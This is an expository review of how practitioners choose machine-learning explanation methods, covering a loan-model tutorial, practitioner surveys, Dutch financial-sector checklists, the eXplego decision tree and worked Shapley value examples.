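# Choosing Interpretability Techniques Systematically: Checklists, Selection Tools and the Evidence on Them

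## How explanation methods differ and how practitioners choose them now

An explanation method, or interpretability technique, is a procedure that takes a machine-learning model, usually with an input or a dataset, and returns information about why the model behaves as it does. Researchers developed these methods because many accurate models, especially neural networks, are too complicated to understand by inspecting their parameters. There are now many methods for answering different questions. Some summarise what drives a model's predictions in general, while others explain one prediction about one person.

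The field has no agreed way to choose an explanation method. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Interpretable machine learning* that it was unclear how to select a method for a particular problem and audience. Since then, researchers and companies have proposed checklists, decision trees, scoring programs and language-model assistants to reduce the guesswork. It is hard to establish whether any of these leads to better choices, partly because researchers still disagree about what counts as an explanation.

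### One loan model and three audiences

A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit of explanation methods from IBM Research, uses the example of a bank that screens applications for home-equity credit with a model. The data are 10,459 anonymised applications from real homeowners. Each application has 23 features (input variables), including the number of accounts the applicant has paid on time and a consolidated risk score, where higher is better. A small neural network predicts whether the applicant will go two years without falling 90 days behind on a payment. Its predictions are correct for 72.2% of the applications held back from training.

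A developer suspects a bug in a bank's lending model, a loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation, and an applicant wants to know why the bank rejected the application.

The developer mostly needs a global explanation, one that describes the behaviour of the whole model. A local explanation covers a single prediction and could easily fail to show a bug in, for example, how the bank handles missing values. One way to get a global view is to replace the neural network with a model simple enough to read directly. The tutorial does this with an algorithm that searches for short logical rules. The entire resulting model consists of two rules. It predicts trouble if the risk score is 75 or below and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or if the score is 72 or below and the applicant has more than 17. It is right 69.7% of the time.

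A second readable model in the tutorial adds up 36 weighted terms drawn from 14 of the features. It reaches 72.6%, about the same as the neural network, though the comparison is rough because the tutorial cleans the data differently for the two models. Plotting this model feature by feature shows that under 1% of applicants have revolving debt above their credit limit. The developer can then check whether this is real or an error in the data.

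The bank lost almost no accuracy by using a readable model here, but that will not always be so. Murdoch and colleagues recommend readable models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and expect them to lose accuracy on harder problems such as image analysis. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, that nobody knows how to build language models in a readable form. That leaves post hoc methods, which people apply to a finished model without changing its predictions.

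The loan officer can use a post hoc method that explains by example. In the tutorial, the neural network rejected applicant 1272, and the method retrieves five past applicants whom the model also rejected, weighting them by how well they represent this one. The closest match, with a weight of 0.78, had a risk score of 73 and 19 satisfactory accounts, compared with the applicant's 65 and 17. An experienced officer can judge whether the comparison is fair. The least similar of the five has a risk score of 0, while the other four range from 55 to 73. The tutorial doesn't mention this, but the zero looks like a filled-in missing value, and the developer would want to know about it.

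A counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output, is more useful to the applicant. For applicant 1272, the tutorial's method searches for the smallest such change and finds one involving three features: the risk score would have to rise from 65 to about 81, the average age of the applicant's accounts from 52 months to about 66, and the number of satisfactory accounts from 17 to about 21. The two-rule model requires no search, because the same applicant could see from the rules that a score of 76 alone would have been enough. The two answers differ because they describe different models, and only the first helps someone the neural network turned down.

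None of the three has yet used the most common kind of explanation, feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. The usual tools are SHAP and LIME, which both vary the input and measure how the prediction changes. SHAP divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when features are added one at a time, in every possible order.

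In a made-up example with two features, a model approves half of all applicants, so the estimate starts at 0.50. Knowing only the risk score moves it to 0.30, knowing only the account history moves it to 0.45, and knowing both moves it to 0.20. The risk score's effect is −0.20 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second (from 0.45 to 0.20), which averages to −0.225. The account history's effect is −0.05 if it comes first and −0.10 if it comes second, which averages to −0.075. The two averages add up to −0.30, the total change from 0.50 to 0.20.

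A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. The two-rule model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. The bank can easily check a counterfactual by feeding the altered application back in and seeing whether the prediction flips, as it does in the tutorial. Attribution scores are harder to check. Moshkovitz and colleagues list several tests in use, such as scrambling the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes, or removing supposedly important features and retraining. A method can pass one test and fail another, which leaves no settled answer to whether it is faithful.

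An explanation also has to be relevant, as well as faithful. Murdoch and colleagues treat relevancy as a separate requirement, meaning that an explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem that audience cares about. Applicant 1272 can do little with the advice to have older accounts except wait, and the risk score is a summary that somebody else computes. A method could score well on every technical test and still be the wrong choice for this applicant.

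### Selection aids and the evidence for them

A selection aid is any checklist, tree, card, score or program that uses facts about the model, the task and the audience to recommend explanation methods or narrow them down. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), an early example from the IBM group behind the toolkit, arranges explanation methods in a small decision tree. At the branches, the user chooses whether to explain the data or the model, whether to explain one prediction or all of them, whether to use a readable model or a post hoc method, and finally what form the explanation should take. The loan officer's answers lead to methods that return similar past cases, while the rejected applicant's lead to methods that explain in terms of features.

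The tree's last branch does not separate SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, which all belong on the same leaf. If a rejected applicant asked what to change, a bank following the tree could therefore end up with a table of attribution scores. Arya and colleagues pick a counterfactual-style method there because it is the one their toolkit contains. Their argument for the tree is a walkthrough with imagined bank staff and customers, which shows that the tree can produce an answer but not that the answer is good advice.

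Better support for a selection aid can come in four forms, which differ considerably in strength. *Usability evidence* shows that people can operate the aid and like it. *Consistency evidence* shows that the aid gives the same recommendation when its users, weights or settings vary. For example, it might show that two data scientists at the bank who enter the same loan case get the same method. Neither shows whether the recommendation is right, since a decision tree that recommended LIME to everyone would be perfectly consistent and very easy to use.

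*Choice evidence* shows that people with the aid pick more suitable methods than people without it, with suitability judged by a standard independent of the aid. If the aid's own criteria were the standard, the aid would always do well. *Outcome evidence* shows that the chosen explanations improve a real task, for example that the developer finds more bugs or the loan officer makes fewer wrong decisions. It takes the most resources of the four to collect, and the bank should care about it most.

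### What people do today

A selection aid has to improve on how people choose without one. The most recent figures on this come from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of the 43 people who replied, nine had worked only with readable models. The main results cover the other 34, because questions about choosing and checking post hoc methods did not apply to those nine. Respondents could tick several answers to each question.

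| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| *Why they chose the method* | |
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% |
| *What they found difficult* | |
| Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% |
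| Fitting the method into an existing workflow | 38.2% |
| Computing resources or data | 29.4% |
| Setting the method's parameters | 26.5% |
| Not knowing which method to choose | 23.5% |
| Finding an off-the-shelf implementation | 11.8% |

Respondents chose methods for convenience and reputation much more often than for research backing. However, none of the listed reasons clearly means "this method fitted the question I had", so the survey doesn't show how many people chose by fit. Some of those who ticked "easy to implement" may first have narrowed their options to suitable methods and then picked the most convenient one.

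The field they had to narrow was wide. Feature attribution was the most popular class, which 24 of the 34 had used, and within that class alone they named 16 different techniques. So a person who has correctly worked out that they need attribution scores has still done only part of the choosing. The supply keeps growing as well. In the same paper Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By that count 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% included a study with human users. (The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.)

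Of the 34 respondents, 23.5% did not know which method to choose and 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Taken at face value, these figures make selection a real difficulty but a less common one than evaluation, and even a perfect selection aid would not solve the evaluation problem. But the 23.5% could well be an underestimate, because someone who picks the popular method and cannot test the result has no way of finding out that they picked badly, and will probably not report that choosing was hard. Consistent with this, eight respondents said they had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were because the explanations matched what they expected.

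The sample is too small to lean on these numbers heavily. The 23.5% is eight people and the 44.1% is fifteen. Even if the 34 had been a random draw from everyone who uses explanation methods, the first figure would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 40%, and the second with 29% to 61%. And it was not a random draw: 70.6% of respondents worked in academia and only 17.6% in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to answer, which should temper the finding that about three quarters said their method had helped moderately or significantly. (The paper closes with a five-point checklist, but it is for judging explainability papers and not for choosing methods.)

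For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and referrals. They summarised current practice for eight of the 14 as "no standard practices", although two of those eight mentioned SHAP elsewhere in the interviews. Seven complained about the lack of a standard approach and described deciding case by case. Data scientists tended to use SHAP or LIME for technical audiences but had no standard method for end users such as the rejected applicant. The most common challenge in the study, named by ten of the 14, was communicating with non-technical people.

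One of them, who had worked on detecting car-insurance fraud, said that fraudsters could learn from a detailed explanation of why a claim looked fraudulent how to get the next one through. A selection aid could easily leave out this risk. Nine of the 14 mentioned similar trade-offs with security or privacy. The loan case has the same problem, since applicants could use a counterfactual to work out what to fake as well as what to improve.

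A second interview study covers people who work on language-processing models. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, approached 94 experts and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. Their list of participants has ten from industry and five from universities, but their discussion of limitations gives nine and six. Eight interviewees used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used a gradient-based method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word. Those who used less common methods mostly did so alongside SHAP or LIME, to get another type of explanation or to compare results.

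People in quite different jobs therefore choose the same two tools, SHAP and LIME. This may be reasonable, since most of the projects in the second study were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs, and both tools suit those. But 11 of the 15 interviewees said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The obstacles they named were missing guidelines, a lack of benchmarks for comparing explanations, and software libraries that are no longer maintained. Several also said that their usual methods require too much computation to be feasible on large language models. The unmaintained libraries and heavy computation may partly explain why ease of implementation ranked first in the 2026 survey.

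### Misreading the tool one has

Choosing a technique well would achieve little if people misread the result, and an older experiment suggests that they often do. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and one of two interpretability tools, assigned at random, and watched them work. Five got SHAP, and the other six got a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up one curve per feature, so users can look at each curve separately.

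The model used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The data had four faults. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. They raised two more problems through direct questions, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work today. They scored generously, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem as finding it.

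Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, mostly through the direct questions. Four people noticed the problem with the ages, three noticed that education appeared twice, three noticed the arbitrary grouping of working hours and one noticed the duplicated job categories. The 11 participants therefore found an average of one of these four problems each. Yet when rating how confident they were that they understood the plots, they gave a score of 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the peak at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

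Some practitioners gave popularity as a reason to trust the tool. One said that since it was publicly available it "must be doing something right", and another, who admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were, was reassured by its popularity. Nearly half of the 2026 respondents still gave popularity as a reason for their choice.

A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and tools. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis on a plot explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for a plot of the whole model. Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for about half of the respondents so that the least important features appeared at the top. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did.

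The study used one table of census data and the 2020 versions of two tools, so it doesn't show how well people read the methods now used on language models. It does provide some evidence that the choice of tool matters. Survey participants with the GAM answered factual questions about their plots more accurately than those with SHAP and reported less mental effort. However, the two groups saw different models, so the tools may not fully explain these differences. Computing SHAP values for the GAM took too long, so the SHAP group got an ensemble of decision trees with almost the same accuracy (90.4% against 90.7%).

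## The Utrecht checklist for the Dutch financial sector

A written list of questions is the simplest kind of selection aid. HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht built a detailed one between November 2021 and November 2022 with the bank de Volksbank, the technology company Researchable, and Floryn, which lends to small and medium-sized businesses. *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (van den Berg, van der Haas and colleagues, 2022) presents the checklist and describes how it was developed. The checklist is meant to help developers give a meaningful explanation to everyone who needs one, so choosing a technique is only one of the many decisions it covers.

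### How the researchers compiled it

The researchers first extracted 75 "aspects", meaning considerations or choices that come up during a project, from 32 papers on putting explainability or AI ethics into practice. They extracted 35 from 19 papers on the financial sector. They then held 15 interviews at Floryn and de Volksbank, with employees ranging from data scientists to senior managers. The interviews covered four systems: two at Floryn, for accepting and reviewing clients, and two at de Volksbank, for managing arrears and for personal finance in its banking app. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts with the aspects from the literature. This produced 254 quotations under 41 aspects, and they ranked the aspects by how often each came up.

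A workshop with the three companies confirmed the aspects. The researchers turned them into a checklist, and two focus groups with 19 participants in total commented on it.

Labelling interviews with topics from the literature is a good way to avoid leaving out a topic, but it makes it harder to find topics the literature lacks. Counting mentions shows only what people are thinking about, so it could not establish which technique works best for which audience.

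### Checkpoints, stages and roles

The finished list has 18 checkpoints containing 49 questions. Two checkpoints concern policy for the whole organisation, and the other 16 concern a single system, or "use case". Each is assigned to one of three stages of a machine-learning project: business and data understanding, model development, or model operations. The researchers condensed these stages from a standard process model called CRISP-ML(Q). Each checkpoint also has a responsible role, for the person who makes the choice, and an accountable role, for the person who approves it. Hogeschool Utrecht's *Checklist Explainable AI*, a stand-alone version, prints the stage and roles beside the questions.

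| Checkpoint | Questions | Stage | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Organisation* | | | | |
| Principles for explainability | 2 | All | AI management | Senior management |
| How to design, deliver and evaluate explanation systems | 6 | All | AI process owner | AI management |
| *Single system* | | | | |
| Level of transparency and explainability | 4 | Understanding | Business analyst, model developer | Model owner |
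| Goal of the AI system | 3 | Understanding | Business analyst | Product owner |
| Stakeholders of the AI system | 1 | Understanding | Business analyst | Product owner |
| Risks of the AI system | 3 | Understanding | Business analyst | Product owner |
| Type of model | 3 | Development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Data | 3 | Development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Who needs an explanation | 1 | Development | Model developer | Model owner |
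| What they need | 3 | Development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Goal of the explanations | 4 | Development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Risks of the explanations | 2 | Development | Business analyst | Product owner |
| What to explain to whom | 2 | Development | Business analyst | Product owner |
| How to deliver the explanation | 6 | Development | Model developer | Model owner, product owner |
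| Method | 1 | Development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Technique | 1 | Development | Model developer | Model owner |
| Tool | 1 | Development | Model developer | Model owner |
| How to evaluate the explanations | 3 | Operations | Model validator | Product owner |

Oddly, under the checklist's order, teams set the required level of explainability in the understanding stage but only work out who needs an explanation, and what they need, during development. Van den Berg and colleagues partly address this by advising teams to discuss every checkpoint at the start and return to the relevant ones at each new stage. They also allow teams to drop items in low-risk cases, but recommend keeping an item when in doubt.

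### One credit model, item by item

Floryn's client-acceptance model uses transactions from an applicant's business accounts to predict whether the company's underwriters will accept or reject a loan application. The model helps Floryn process about 70% of requests instantly. Because Floryn's explanations were one of the sources for the checklist, applying the checklist to this case illustrates its questions but does not test them.

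The two main audiences are sales officers, who need to hold a sensible conversation with the applicant, and risk officers, who want to compare the model's predictions with their own decisions. The applicant gets the explanation from the sales officer. Under "what to explain to whom", the team would have to address the fact that the model predicts what underwriters will do. An explanation of its output therefore accounts for an underwriter's probable decision, which may not match whether the business would repay.

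Another question on the checklist is whether to give the explanation before or after the outcome. Sales officers use the explanation during their calls. Timing matters more for risk officers, because an explanation they see before judging an application may sway them, and their agreement with the model then means little. Showing it afterwards gives them two independent opinions to compare. The checklist does not cover this problem, so a team has to spot it unaided.

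In their white paper, Van den Berg and colleagues use "method" for a general approach, "technique" for a specific procedure and "tool" for the software. Floryn's method would be post hoc explanation of single predictions by feature importance. Its technique is SHAP, used alongside a custom-made model, which lets sales officers see at a glance which features count for or against an applicant. Van den Berg and colleagues give a Python library and IBM's AI Explainability 360 as examples of tools, but they do not name the tool Floryn uses.

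The evaluation item lists several measures, including users' understanding of the system, usefulness and satisfaction. A team can test with real users doing their real task, with other people doing a simplified task, or with a calculation that involves no people. The white paper does not describe how Floryn evaluated its explanations. A team that chose a satisfaction questionnaire would have answered the item correctly but learned little, because users can be confident about explanations they have misunderstood. Kaur and colleagues observed this in data scientists, who were confident about plots they had misread.

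The checklist has six questions about delivery and only one about technique, which fits the interview findings. Van den Berg and colleagues call delivery the most urgent topic for further research, because a data scientist can find the most important features with SHAP but has trouble explaining them to colleagues.

### Where the list stops

Suppose Floryn had not yet chosen a technique. Its team has decided to explain single predictions, post hoc and in terms of features, to a sales officer who has no training in machine learning and will be on the phone. The checklist's next question is "What technical method(s) to use to generate explanations (e.g., Shap, Lime, Anchors)?"

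SHAP, LIME and Anchors all fit the answers so far. SHAP and LIME would each give the officer attribution scores. Anchors would give a rule about a few features that, when met, almost always determines the prediction. A hypothetical rule might be that the model rejects 95% of applicants whose account was overdrawn in four of the last six months, whatever else is true of them. A rule like this is easier to explain over the phone, while scores also show what counted in the applicant's favour. The checklist prompts a useful discussion of this trade-off but gives no way to resolve it.

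To choose a technique, the team would need facts about what each one does well and a rule for matching those facts to its requirements. The checklist collects requirements through a question under "goal of the explanations" about the capabilities that the technique must have. But it has no table of which techniques have which capabilities, and no rule for choosing between two that qualify. Decision trees do contain such rules, though the rules may be good or bad. The roles in the checklist don't solve this problem either. If the developer writes "SHAP", the model owner knows who chose it, but can reject it only on the basis of the capabilities that the developer happened to list.

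This is partly deliberate. Van den Berg and colleagues borrow the surgeon Atul Gawande's distinction between read-do and do-confirm lists. With a read-do list, people read each item and then carry it out. With a do-confirm list, they do the work first and then check that they have missed nothing. The Utrecht list is do-confirm, and its makers don't want it used as a box-ticking exercise. They also adopt Gawande's case for checklists, that many failures happen when people fail to apply existing knowledge.

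That argument holds for most of the list, because teams already know that a lender should identify its audience and check which laws apply, but they forget when they are busy. It doesn't hold up well for the question of which technique to use, because the right answer is disputed. A developer who would have used SHAP out of habit can write "SHAP" on the form without reconsidering the choice.

### What testing there was

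The focus groups come closest to usability evidence, and they are a weak form of it, because participants discussed the list and did not use it on a project. The researchers asked them why they found it appealing and what they would improve, which hardly invites the answer that it is not worth having. The white paper reports no tally of the responses. It does include a section of questions and answers based mainly on the groups' remarks, and one of the questions is whether a company can do without a checklist. (The answer is yes, with a warning that the subject is complex.)

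There is no consistency, choice or outcome evidence for the checklist. The white paper ends with a request for readers to try it in practice and report back. It would take little effort to test consistency by giving two teams the Floryn case and comparing the techniques they write down. The teams could easily differ, as nothing on the list would lead them to the same techniques.

### A checklist for insurers and a chart for the AI Act

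The Utrecht group drew on the 11 checks in *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Insurance Domain* (Koster, Kosman and Visser, 2021), an earlier Dutch list designed to extend one from SIVI, the insurance sector's standards institute. The 2021 list's item on post hoc methods reads "What external post-hoc techniques have been used to improve explainability?" As the past tense indicates, a company fills in the form after it has chosen its techniques, to confirm that an application is complete and to reassure business partners and customers. Van den Berg and colleagues describe their own list as more comprehensive, and teams at least get it before they choose.

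Koster and colleagues tested their checklist in four interviews, asking for every item whether it was clear, whether it was relevant and what the company would answer for its own application. This is better usability evidence than Utrecht's, though still thin. The researchers revised the list after each interview, so only the last interviewees saw something close to the final version. None of the four companies had deployed deep learning, and two are listed as using no machine learning, so the interviews hardly tested the item on post hoc techniques.

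In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the bachelor's thesis behind the paper, Koster (2021) also describes how the first draft had separate checks for the requirements an explanation should meet, such as fidelity to the model. Koster removed them as too theoretical after the interview with a small software supplier. This made the form easier to complete, but it removed the properties that could distinguish one technique from another. The same interviewee worried that companies would enter "yes" everywhere and wanted measurable checks. Koster preferred open questions, which force people to explain themselves. Open questions do rule out "yes" as an answer, but a company could still respond with only the name of a technique, such as SHAP.

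*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, a later workshop paper by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (December 2025), focuses on such properties. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) It starts from the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems make decisions about them. The paper reduces 17 properties from earlier work to six: faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, intuitiveness for lay people, verifiability against expert knowledge, actionability, and scalability to large models. A chart then shows which of the six are most important for a given area of application or audience.

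The rejected home-equity applicant from the IBM tutorial shows how the chart works. A loan falls under access to resources, which requires verifiability and actionability. The applicant is the subject of the decision and wants to know how to change it, which requires intuitiveness and actionability. Faithfulness is always required. The user then looks for the method that meets most of these requirements and is technically feasible. A counterfactual is more actionable than SHAP scores, so the chart helps the user choose between two techniques that the tree by Arya and colleagues puts on the same leaf.

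Krutský and colleagues provide a rule for deciding which properties an explanation needs for a given audience, which the Utrecht list lacks. Users still have to know which methods have those properties. The example is a system that monitors students by camera for signs of cheating. Krutský and colleagues say that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model, are interpretable and verifiable and can be faithful, but they give no measurements. Two users who disagree about whether a method is faithful could follow the same rule and choose different methods. The paper reports no test with users.

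### Explanation as a design process

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, describe explanation as a design process that covers who needs the explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it. They object to treating it as a technical problem that a technique can solve. "Who" means developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, or the subjects of decisions. "What" covers whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, whether to describe its behaviour or its internal workings, how much access the method needs and what resources it takes to run. "How" is a choice among numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools. They add that designers should ask at every step whom the choice leaves out.

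Dhar and colleagues include a table that matches methods to audiences, but they call its entries starting points, not prescriptions, and their worked example departs from it. In the example, a hospital wants to explain to clinicians why a model predicts that a patient with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The table lists SHAP and LIME for developers and validators, and counterfactuals for operators, a group that includes clinicians. Dhar and colleagues nevertheless choose SHAP, partly because the hospital needs a method that takes little computation, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the general-purpose version of SHAP as one of the slower methods. They concede that doctors may not understand SHAP values and leave this problem to the delivery step.

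Errors can also enter when the explanation is delivered. In the example's bar chart, the top three factors are a recent emergency admission, low sodium and high blood pressure, but the plain-language sentence replaces high blood pressure with "multiple prior readmissions". The case is invented and the substitution is presumably a slip, but it shows how faithful scores can become an unfaithful explanation after the technique has been chosen.

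A checklist could easily accommodate most of this view. The Utrecht list already covers the audience and its needs, what to explain to whom, and the form, detail and timing of explanations. Dhar and colleagues also want documentation, channels for users' feedback and records of how people use explanations, which would all make reasonable checklist items.

Power is harder to fit into the checklist. All eight roles in the Utrecht scheme are inside the company, and the model developer is responsible for determining what the audience needs. The 15 interviews were also with employees, and Koster and colleagues consulted no consumers either. The Utrecht list includes a question about the harm of not providing an explanation, but a loan applicant has no part in answering it. A stronger version would have the team name the people who will get no explanation and record whether anyone consulted them.

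Dhar and colleagues seem ambivalent about checklists. They say that the "who" question is "not … a checklist of user roles", yet they propose checklists that flag epistemic injustice as future work. This is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, for example by giving developers full detail and rejected applicants a vague sentence. The two positions are compatible if they object only to lists that replace thinking. A do-confirm list leaves the thinking to the team, so it can accommodate a design process, but the more it leaves to judgement, the less it narrows the choice of technique. Dhar and colleagues have not tested their process either, and they present the hospital case as a thought experiment.

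### Checklists for judging research papers

Two checklists from 2026 look similar to the Utrecht one but are for researchers and reviewers. Moshkovitz and colleagues list five criteria for a paper on explainability. The paper should define precisely what its explanations are for, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the stated aim, describe a concrete application, and evaluate the method with people in the intended setting. They note that each criterion is achievable, though perhaps no single paper meets all five.

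Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, focus more on what people can do with a finding. Their six points for researchers are to define a goal, identify an audience, propose concrete actions, try those actions out, use realistic models and data, and measure success by practical results. The last point includes doing better than ordinary alternatives. For example, an interpretability method used to change how a language model behaves should work better than rewording the prompt or training the model a little further. The paper also has a table of audiences, but it lists only kinds of output, such as "explanations tied to domain features" for practitioners, and no methods.

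Either list could help Floryn choose between SHAP and Anchors, but only indirectly. A developer could apply the lists to the papers behind each technique and check, for instance, whether anyone had tried Anchors with lending staff. Papers that met the criteria would also provide the facts about each technique that are missing from the Utrecht list.

The Utrecht evaluation item would also be better if it required a comparison, as Orgad and colleagues do. They warn, citing earlier research, that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. The three evaluation questions on the Utrecht list cover measures, test settings and satisfaction, but none requires Floryn to check whether its sales and risk officers do better with the SHAP scores than without them.

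## Decision trees such as eXplego

Every path in a decision tree ends at a recommendation, whereas the Utrecht checklist ends with a blank line for the technique. IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit came with a small decision tree in 2019, although it put SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals on the same leaf. eXplego, which the Norwegian Computing Center and NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, released in 2023, is a larger tree with one method per leaf. It runs in a web browser.

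In the short paper introducing eXplego, Jullum, Sjødin and colleagues (2023) credit the idea to the "Fairness tree", which helps people choose a measure of bias, and to a 2022 review of classifications of explanation methods, which suggested a decision tree as a guide to choosing. They acknowledge that IBM's scheme is similar, but describe theirs as more comprehensive and more technical, since it is for developers. Each question in the tree comes with practical examples, and each leaf has a plain description of the method, points to watch for and links to software.

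Jullum and colleagues restricted eXplego to post hoc methods for tabular data that are model-agnostic, meaning they can explain any kind of model. They left out text and images because those would need different questions, and they chose model-agnostic methods because they thought developers most needed help with methods they could apply almost anywhere.

### Twelve questions and 13 methods

The tree has 12 questions with two possible answers each. A user answers between two and five of them.

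| Answers | Method | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| *Whole model* | | |
| Features, observing, one at a time | Permutation feature importance | Change in performance after shuffling one feature |
| Features, observing, joint effects | SAGE | Each feature's share of the model's performance |
| Features, changing | ALE plots | Average prediction as one feature changes |
| Training observations | Data Banzhaf | Each observation's contribution to performance |
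| *Specific prediction* | | |
| Features, observing, one at a time | PredDiff | Change in the prediction when one feature becomes unknown |
| Features, observing, joint effects, obey data distribution | Conditional Shapley values | Each feature's share of the prediction, allowing for correlation |
| Features, observing, joint effects, ignore dependence | Marginal Shapley values | Each feature's share of the prediction, ignoring correlation |
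| Features, changing, categorical decision, same decision | Anchors | Conditions that keep the decision the same |
| Features, changing, categorical decision, different decision | Counterfactual explanation | Small changes that would alter the decision |
| Features, changing, continuous prediction, joint effects | LIME | A simple model that imitates the original near this case |
| Features, changing, continuous prediction, one at a time | ICE | Prediction for this case as one feature changes |
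| Training observations, including | Shapley values for cluster importance | Credit for groups of training observations |
| Training observations, changing | Influence functions | Effect of altering training observations |

The distinction between observing and changing is the least familiar. "Observing" is about the difference it makes to know a value, while "changing" is about what would happen if the value were different. For an applicant who earns 400,000 kroner, observing means comparing the prediction with what the model would predict, on average, if the income were unknown. Changing might mean looking at the prediction for an income of 500,000 kroner.

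eXplego helps more than the checklist could with the choice faced by Floryn, the business lender that had to choose between SHAP, LIME and Anchors. SHAP is under "observing", and the other two are under "changing". Anchors is for decisions such as "approve", and LIME is for numbers such as a probability, so the team would have to decide which of these two kinds of output its sales officers want to understand. However, none of the 12 questions is about the audience, so the result is not affected by the fact that the officers have no training in machine learning and will be on the phone.

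On the whole-model side, the tree also lacks a question about whether the user wants to explain the model's performance or its predictions. Permutation importance and SAGE both explain performance. Suppose a lending model relies on a feature that is unrelated to repayment and to the other features. Shuffling that feature would change many predictions but leave average accuracy about the same, so its permutation importance would be close to zero. A developer looking for this kind of bug could answer every question sensibly and still be led to a method that misses it.

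### Two questions about one rejected loan

In *Introduction to XAI*, a guest lecture at a Norwegian business school, Jullum (2024) used the example of a bank that grants a loan if its model predicts a chance of default below 10%. The model predicts a 20% chance that Peter will default, so the bank rejects his application. Peter wants to know how to get a loan.

Peter is asking about a specific prediction. He is interested in features, since he cannot do anything about the training data, and he wants to know about changing them. The fourth question is whether the user cares about a categorical decision or a continuous prediction, and Peter cares about being approved, whatever the exact percentage. The last question is whether the user wants to see what would keep the decision the same or what would change it. Peter wants a different decision, so the path ends at a counterfactual explanation.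 An approved applicant who wanted to know which circumstances had secured the loan would end at Anchors.

A user who reaches the counterfactual leaf must still choose a search algorithm. Jullum sorts these algorithms into three classes, but the tree has no branch for choosing among them. Jullum also lists four properties of a good counterfactual: it should be realistic, be something the person can act on, change the decision, and differ little from the person's current situation.

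In another of Jullum's examples, a developer at the bank looks at the same application and asks how including age in the model affected the predicted chance of default. The question is again about a specific prediction and its features, but the developer chooses observing because they want to know what the information about age contributed. Age probably matters in combination with other features, such as income, so the developer then chooses joint effects. That leads to Shapley values and to a fifth question, whether to obey the data distribution or ignore the dependence between features.

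### The question about dependent features

Computing a Shapley value requires the model's expected output when only some of the features are known, so the software has to fill in the rest. For marginal Shapley values, it draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones. For conditional Shapley values, it uses values that are plausible given the known ones.

A simple model shows the difference. Let x1 be a person's income and x2 their rent, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The model is f(x) = x1, so it outputs the income and doesn't use the rent. The output to explain is 2, for a person with x1 = x2 = 2.

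| What is known | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 2 | 2 |
| Rent only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two columns differ only when the rent alone is known. The marginal version draws incomes from everyone, and they average 0. The conditional version draws them from people whose rent is 2, and their average income is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

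A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over the two orders of the features. In the marginal version, income adds 2 in either order (from 0 to 2), so it gets 2. Rent adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0. In the conditional version, income adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second (from 1.6 to 2), which averages to 1.2. Rent adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.8.

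The marginal values are therefore (2, 0) and the conditional values are (1.2, 0.8), and both pairs add up to the output of 2. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a general formula for two features that produces the same conditional values. The two versions agree when the features are uncorrelated, and the conditional values approach (1, 1) as the correlation approaches 1.

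The earlier choice between considering features one at a time and considering their joint effects also matters here. PredDiff, as Jullum and colleagues describe it, treats one feature as unknown and the others as known, and replaces the unknown feature with a conditional expectation. It would score income at 0.4 and rent at 0. The income score is low because income can mostly be inferred from rent.

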